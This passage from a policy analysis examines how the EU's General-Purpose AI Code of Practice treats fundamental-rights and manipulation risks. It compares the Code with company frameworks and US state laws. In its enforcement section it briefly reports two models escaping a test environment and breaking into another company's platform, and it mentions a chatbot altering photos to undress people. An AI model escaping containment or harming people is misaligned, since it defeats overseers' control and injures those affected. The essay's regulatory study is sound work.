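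A provider can also skip the external evaluation for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer", meaning no riskier than a reference model. The Code (Samwald et al.) accepts as a reference any sufficiently well-understood model that was on the market before the Code's publication, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider could therefore compare a new model with an older one that nobody had properly tested for discrimination. It would still need benchmark results showing that the new model scored no higher than the older one, so the exemption would not cover a clearly more biased model.

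### Whether "optional" still describes the rule

Under the final Code, the company whose model ranks applicants lower for writing in a regional or minority dialect must look for risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination. It must also analyse the risks it lists, and the sources of risk it must consider include discriminatory bias and the number of users.

A company can still decide, at the last step, that the bias is no worse in advanced models than in older ones and so is not systemic. Measure 2.1 doesn't require it to run a test first. The demanding standards for evaluations apply only after a risk has been identified, although answering the question properly would require comparing stronger and weaker models. A recital mentions that less advanced methods are enough where they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. That is a high standard, and the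 AI Office could use it to challenge a company that dismissed discrimination after a quick look at the literature.

The search for risks is mandatory, and the full assessment is conditional, since a provider must carry it out if a risk meets the three essential conditions. Calling the assessment "optional" is misleading because a provider that wrongly rejects a risk has broken its commitment. But the provider applies the conditions to its own model, and nobody has to approve its answer before release. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, calls the third draft's second list an "only if you find it" category. The final Code keeps that category and adds a duty to look for such risks.

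### The new definition of harmful manipulation

Some risks to democracy now fall more clearly under one of the four named risks, so a provider must assess them whether or not they are specific to its model's capabilities. The third draft covered only targeted distortion of behaviour that changed people's decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. The final definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual, whether a model helps to influence large numbers of people or a few who make especially important decisions.

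The addition of "beliefs" is important because a provider no longer has to show that anybody acted differently, which would be very hard to prove in an election with a secret ballot. The final Code also drops the requirement of significant harm, although "distortion" still implies something worse than ordinary argument. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, but does not limit the risk to them. A campaign that used a chatbot to spread false claims in millions of personal conversations would fit the definition much better than before.

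The chairs add that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights", including by exploiting people's protected characteristics. Here, damage to rights is a possible consequence of manipulation, not a separate risk to assess. A hiring tool that ranks people unfairly manipulates no one, so this sentence does not cover the harm it causes. The definition also omits elections, which the second draft's definition mentioned.

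In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the negotiators had also warned of foreign interference, which now fits easily under harmful manipulation. That category would arguably also cover a company that deliberately slanted its own model to change the views of a large population, since that would be strategic. It would not cover an unintended slant or a wrong polling date. For those, a provider has to rely on its general search for risks, whose examples include democratic processes and false content.

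The final definition omits the third draft's example of large-scale fraud, its reference to a model's propensity to manipulate as well as its capability, and its instruction that providers use the Commission's guidelines on banned manipulative systems. Without the link to those guidelines, the definition depends less on the kinds of technique that the AI Act already prohibits.

### How the protesters reacted

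Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators who had written to the Commission in March, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). He added that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

Benifei also joined Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak and the Irish member Michael McNamara in a new protest. They complained that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment and mitigation. In a letter that Voss posted on LinkedIn, they wrote that the Code still narrowed the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty. They also asked why Parliament had not been consulted on the changes when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

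These positions conflict less than they appear to. The final chapter handles the search for rights risks better than the third draft did, but the duty to publish is narrower and the condition about capabilities remains. Their complaint about procedure is separate, and would be fair even if the text had improved in every respect. Andrews does not report a reply from the Commission.

Civil society was similarly divided. WITNESS subtitled *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) "Progress Made, But the Real Test Lies Ahead", and Marcelin and Apraxine write that civil society representatives acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. The co-chairs of the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act welcomed the completed Code on 16 July.

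The technology lobby was not satisfied either. Boniface de Champris of CCIA told the press that the Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, though he accepted that the chairs had streamlined the safety measures. He thought some of the copyright provisions had got worse. In Andrews's account, he does not mention the compulsory search for rights risks, which suggests that the industry did not regard it as the most burdensome part of the Code.

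### Why the Commission and the AI Board accepted it

The Commission published its opinion on the Code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for models began to apply. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It noted that the Code contained no formal performance indicators but considered its reporting commitments adequate for the time being. The second draft had included such indicators.

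According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the European Commission found that the Code contributes to the proper application of the AI Act and left the AI Board to make its own assessment. The Commission now says that both it and the Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool.

This was a setback for the negotiators' reading of the law. If Article 55 required every provider in the strictest class to assess all the rights risks in Article 3(65), a Code that let providers reject some of them for lack of specificity would not adequately cover that duty. By approving the Code, the Commission accepted that providers may apply a specificity condition. It did not decide how much advanced models must worsen a risk for it to qualify, or whether wider use counts.

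The approval also gives signatories less protection than they might expect, because under the Code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If the AI Office or a court later adopted a broader meaning of "specific", a provider that had ruled out discrimination as a systemic risk under a narrower one could still have breached Article 55. According to CADE, the Commission can reassess the Code's adequacy, and the AI Office is expected to coordinate updates at least every two years, so the wording of Appendix 1.2 should come up for review by the summer of 2027.

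## What providers assess in practice, and whether the regime favours catastrophic risks

Under the final Code, a company must look for risks to fundamental rights, but it can conclude that none of them is systemic. It must always treat cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic. Critics say this makes EU regulation favour catastrophic risks over harms that people already suffer. Whether they are right depends partly on how companies and the AI Office have applied the Code since August 2025.

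### Who or what the critics blame

Hugging Face made this complaint in December 2024, before the third draft, when large-scale discrimination was still on the compulsory list. It objected that the first draft gave too much weight to "remote and unlikely hazards". It thought the main danger was accidental harm from companies deploying immature AI very widely. One of its examples was a fault in AI-written code that causes a worldwide outage, like the one caused by a failure at the security firm CrowdStrike. Another was a model that summarises people's histories for the officials who decide on their unemployment benefits. Neither example involves a malicious user or a model that escapes human control.

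Hugging Face attributed the list to the influence of large developers. Several had already published safety plans on the same subjects, so the chairs could expect them to accept a code covering those subjects. Smaller companies and outside groups would then have to "fight harder" to be heard. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in rules that suit small and open developers, but the chairs' explainer later confirmed that they wanted to build on the companies' existing frameworks.

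Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed industry more directly. They saw the third draft as a sign that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests", and contrasted harms to rights that are already happening with "theoretical or long-term existential risks".

Hacker and colleagues also criticise the Code for sidelining discrimination, but they blame the Act more. They call it a "conceptual error" to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. In finance, where the term comes from, regulators worry about failures that spread from one institution to another. Discrimination could similarly become systemic if hiring, lending and content moderation all depended on one biased model, or on several models with the same flaw. A company that tests only its own model would miss the second case. On this view, the regime favours dangers that come from a single powerful model, which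 is slightly different from favouring catastrophic risks.

None of these critics bases the argument on the chairs' research backgrounds. Those backgrounds alone cannot explain the change between December and March, because the same chairs had required providers to assess discrimination in their first two drafts. People might understandably suspect the chairs' backgrounds because Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, but another chair, Schaake, is a former politician.

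The Act's wording did not change in those months either, so it cannot fully explain the shift. The chairs may have come to read it more strictly. In their introductory note to the final chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Industry pressure may also have made a strict reading more attractive, and there is no good public evidence of which factor mattered more.

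The Act has also frustrated people who worry mainly about catastrophes. AI Frontiers points out that the Code does not apply to models that a company uses only for its own AI research, because the Act regulates models on the EU market, and calls this a crucial gap in addressing loss of control. The Code's chairs probably would not have left this gap if they had been free to adopt a safety researcher's priorities.

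### The defence of the four risks

The chairs' supporters can reply that the four risks are the ones that other laws cover least, and that harmful manipulation is partly a harm to democracy. Both points have some force, but they are hard to combine. Hacker and colleagues note that manipulation is the only one of the four with any real connection to fundamental rights, and also the one that overlaps with the Digital Services Act. Manipulation is therefore the best evidence that the list isn't purely about catastrophes, but also the risk whose inclusion is least justified by a gap in other laws.

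Manipulation is a useful test of how the Code works, because the Code made companies assess it and some were unfamiliar with it. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's main safety policy did not address it. If companies now assess manipulation seriously, the Code has given democratic processes some protection, even though it does not list risks to them separately.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic cover

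OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the safety framework that the Code requires. It lists only the same four systemic risks as the Code. OpenAI describes a "holistic" search for risks of severe harm that draws on its own research, academics, industry bodies and governments, but does not say that it looks for risks to fundamental rights.

OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber offence and CBRN risks. The highest cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI also defines three tiers for loss of control, most of them provisional.

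OpenAI treats manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. Its definition includes election interference, an example the chairs had dropped from theirs, so it evidently recognises the danger to democracy. But it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no risk tiers for it.

OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model addresses influence operations better than testing the model before release. The argument has some merit, because the effect of persuasive AI depends a good deal on who uses it and how many people they reach. But the Code requires model evaluations and measurable tiers for harmful manipulation. Unless the full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office contains more than the summary, OpenAI is not yet meeting the commitments it made by signing the Code.

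OpenAI also writes that it "may" consult outside experts, including independent evaluators. If it has identified only the four risks, those evaluators have no reason to examine others, as the civil society groups predicted in the joint letter CDT published.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. A summary of its commitments updated on 23 July 2026 includes harmful manipulation in the same framework. The December announcement may have been incomplete, but if Anthropic added the risk later, the EU Code is the most likely reason, because the announcement was about a Californian law that does not require Anthropic to cover manipulation.

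The July summary also mentions work on discrimination, child safety, election integrity and political even-handedness, but Anthropic lists these subjects separately from its compliance framework and does not describe any of them as a systemic risk. If they were in the framework, the Code would require Anthropic to set acceptance criteria, run rigorous evaluations and hold back a model that failed. Because they are not, Anthropic decides for itself what to test and what to do about the results.

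Anthropic seems to have understood the Code from the start as mainly about catastrophes. In its statement on signing, it singled out the assessment of "catastrophic risks", particularly those from CBRN weapons.

These two companies cannot represent all the signatories. The European Commission lists 21 that signed the whole Code, besides xAI. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, includes two more frameworks issued after the duties began: xAI's, dated 20 August 2025, and Google DeepMind's, dated 22 September 2025. xAI therefore had a risk framework about four months before Grok began altering photographs to undress people.

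### How METR turned the Code into a template

METR, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, has written sample frameworks for companies to adapt, which show how it read each version of the Code. It wrote them for an imaginary company "aiming to address potential catastrophic risks", so it was not trying to cover every subject equally. It also warns that the samples may not fully comply with the Code.

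The first version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, from April 2025, follows the third draft of the Code. In it, an imaginary company commits to evaluating its models for four categories of systemic risk. METR added exploratory research to find unforeseen risks, but its summary of the process does not mention fundamental rights. The third draft said that providers "shall" also select other risks that met its conditions, but a company whose model was biased against speakers of a particular dialect could have adopted METR's sample without considering whether discrimination was one of those risks.

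After the final Code appeared, METR revised the sample. In the August 2025 version, the company reviews risks to public health, public safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and considers bias as one of the model's possible tendencies. It also explains in its model card, the document that a developer publishes with a model, which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. The Code does not require those reasons. The revision is good evidence that the compulsory search for risks was more than a change of wording, because the requirement altered a template designed to prevent catastrophes.

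The revision still left rights in a weak position. METR's examples of risks to review included threats to free expression and critical infrastructure, but not discrimination or privacy, the concerns raised most often in the protests. The company "always" selects the four named risks, but decides whether to select any other risk based partly on whether it stems from advanced capabilities.

METR also had trouble with manipulation. It defined a tier for cyber offence that a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical expert eight hours, but left the corresponding tier for manipulation blank. It suggested some safeguards, such as working with social media platforms to limit uses that would favour particular political groups. But none of its 17 example scenarios of harm is mainly about manipulation.

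METR and OpenAI left the same gap, so the difficulty is probably technical as well as a matter of priorities. It doesn't look insurmountable, because researchers have measured in large experiments how far conversations with AI move people's opinions. A company could define a tier by comparing its model with skilled human persuaders.

In November 2025 METR revised the sample again, partly to reflect the new Californian law. It kept the review of risks to fundamental rights but removed all the examples, so a company that relied on the sample would have less guidance on what to look for.

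The table compares the companies' public descriptions of their frameworks with METR's samples.

| Framework | The four named risks | Search for rights or societal risks | Any other risk named as systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All four, with no tiers for manipulation | General search for severe harm | None |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Three, without manipulation | Not mentioned | None |
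| Anthropic, July 2026 | All four | Separate work on discrimination, child safety and elections | None |
| METR sample, April 2025 | All four | Exploratory research, with no mention of rights | None |
| METR sample, August 2025 | All four, with the manipulation tier left blank | Yes, with examples | Left to the company |
| METR sample, November 2025 | All four | Yes, without examples | Left to the company |

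These two companies' public documents favour catastrophic risks more strongly than the Code itself does. The Code requires providers to search for risks to fundamental rights, but neither company publicly describes such a search as part of its compliance work.

### What only the AI Office can see

The companies may still have searched without publishing the results. They send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office but need not publish more than summaries. OpenAI, for example, may have compared bias in its newest and older models, found no increase, and described the work in a confidential report. It may instead have considered the question only briefly, and nobody outside the company and the AI Office can tell which happened.

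Outsiders can, however, test the models themselves. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents one attempt to produce evidence meant for use under the Code. In one test, which used scenarios based on rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, the models' grades ranged from C- to F. In another, the researchers gave a model the same human-rights scenarios twice, telling it once to defend individual liberty and once to defend state authority, and counted a wide gap between the two answers as a failure. Grades on this test ranged from B+ to F-.

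The second test is hard to interpret, because a model that simply follows instructions will also give different answers. Low grades alone cannot show that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Researchers would have to compare them with weaker models' grades on the same tests. But poor results would still give the AI Office a reason to question a company that reported finding no rights risk worth assessing.

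### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. That article covers every systemic risk, so the AI Office could have asked how each company searched for risks to rights, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

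The Commission included threats to fundamental rights when it listed providers' duties on 31 July. Since then, the incidents that have drawn public attention to the AI Office have mostly concerned security. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes one from July. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

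In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. That uncertainty matters for rights too, because a provider could doubt whether a pattern of biased rankings is serious enough to report.

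A regulator can reasonably give priority to models that break into other companies' computers, but the AI Office has few people to do anything else at the same time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, whereas the chairs had wanted 100 for the safety unit alone. Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

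The AI Office has opened three channels that could bring rights harms to its attention. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach within the Office's exclusive remit, and people who work with AI providers can report one confidentially. The third channel is for downstream companies, and 高 describes it as covering the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A recruitment firm that found dialect bias in a model it had bought could use this channel, even if the provider had never treated discrimination as systemic. Such reports partly make up for a provider's poor search for risks, but only after somebody has noticed the harm.

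The AI Office can also influence how companies read the Code because it chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be an obvious place to agree on what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means, but the AI Office should not leave the question to its members, because a broad answer would give them more work.

In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which requires providers to decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The report interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, then gives companies a checklist. It does not deal with rights risks. A similar report on Measure 2.1, which governs how providers identify risks, would be more useful to everyone in this dispute. It could give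 companies a method for comparing bias in stronger and weaker models well before the Code's first regular update, due by the summer of 2027.

### California and New York

American state laws focus on catastrophes much more openly than the Code does. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

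New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 concerned "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from CBRN weapons or a model's autonomous criminal conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

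A model that unfairly costs thousands of people a job interview would fall well outside both definitions. So would one that helped a campaign to deceive millions of voters, unless the deception also led to deaths or damage on the required scale and in one of the listed ways. The EU text is clearly broader. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also includes a high level of protection for fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment in its overarching objective.

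In practice the difference may shrink, because companies can write one framework for both the EU and California. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both the EU's systemic risks and the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53. Its definition covers severe harm, "including" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The definition allows for other harms, but its only figures come from SB 53. OpenAI also follows SB 53 in describing loss of control as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Anthropic likewise uses its compliance framework for both SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements".

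A shared framework saves work and is acceptable if it meets the stricter law on each point. Adopting California's definition does not narrow a company's duties under Article 55. EU rules also appear to have influenced the frameworks, since both companies now list harmful manipulation, which California does not require. Neither has publicly added discrimination or privacy.
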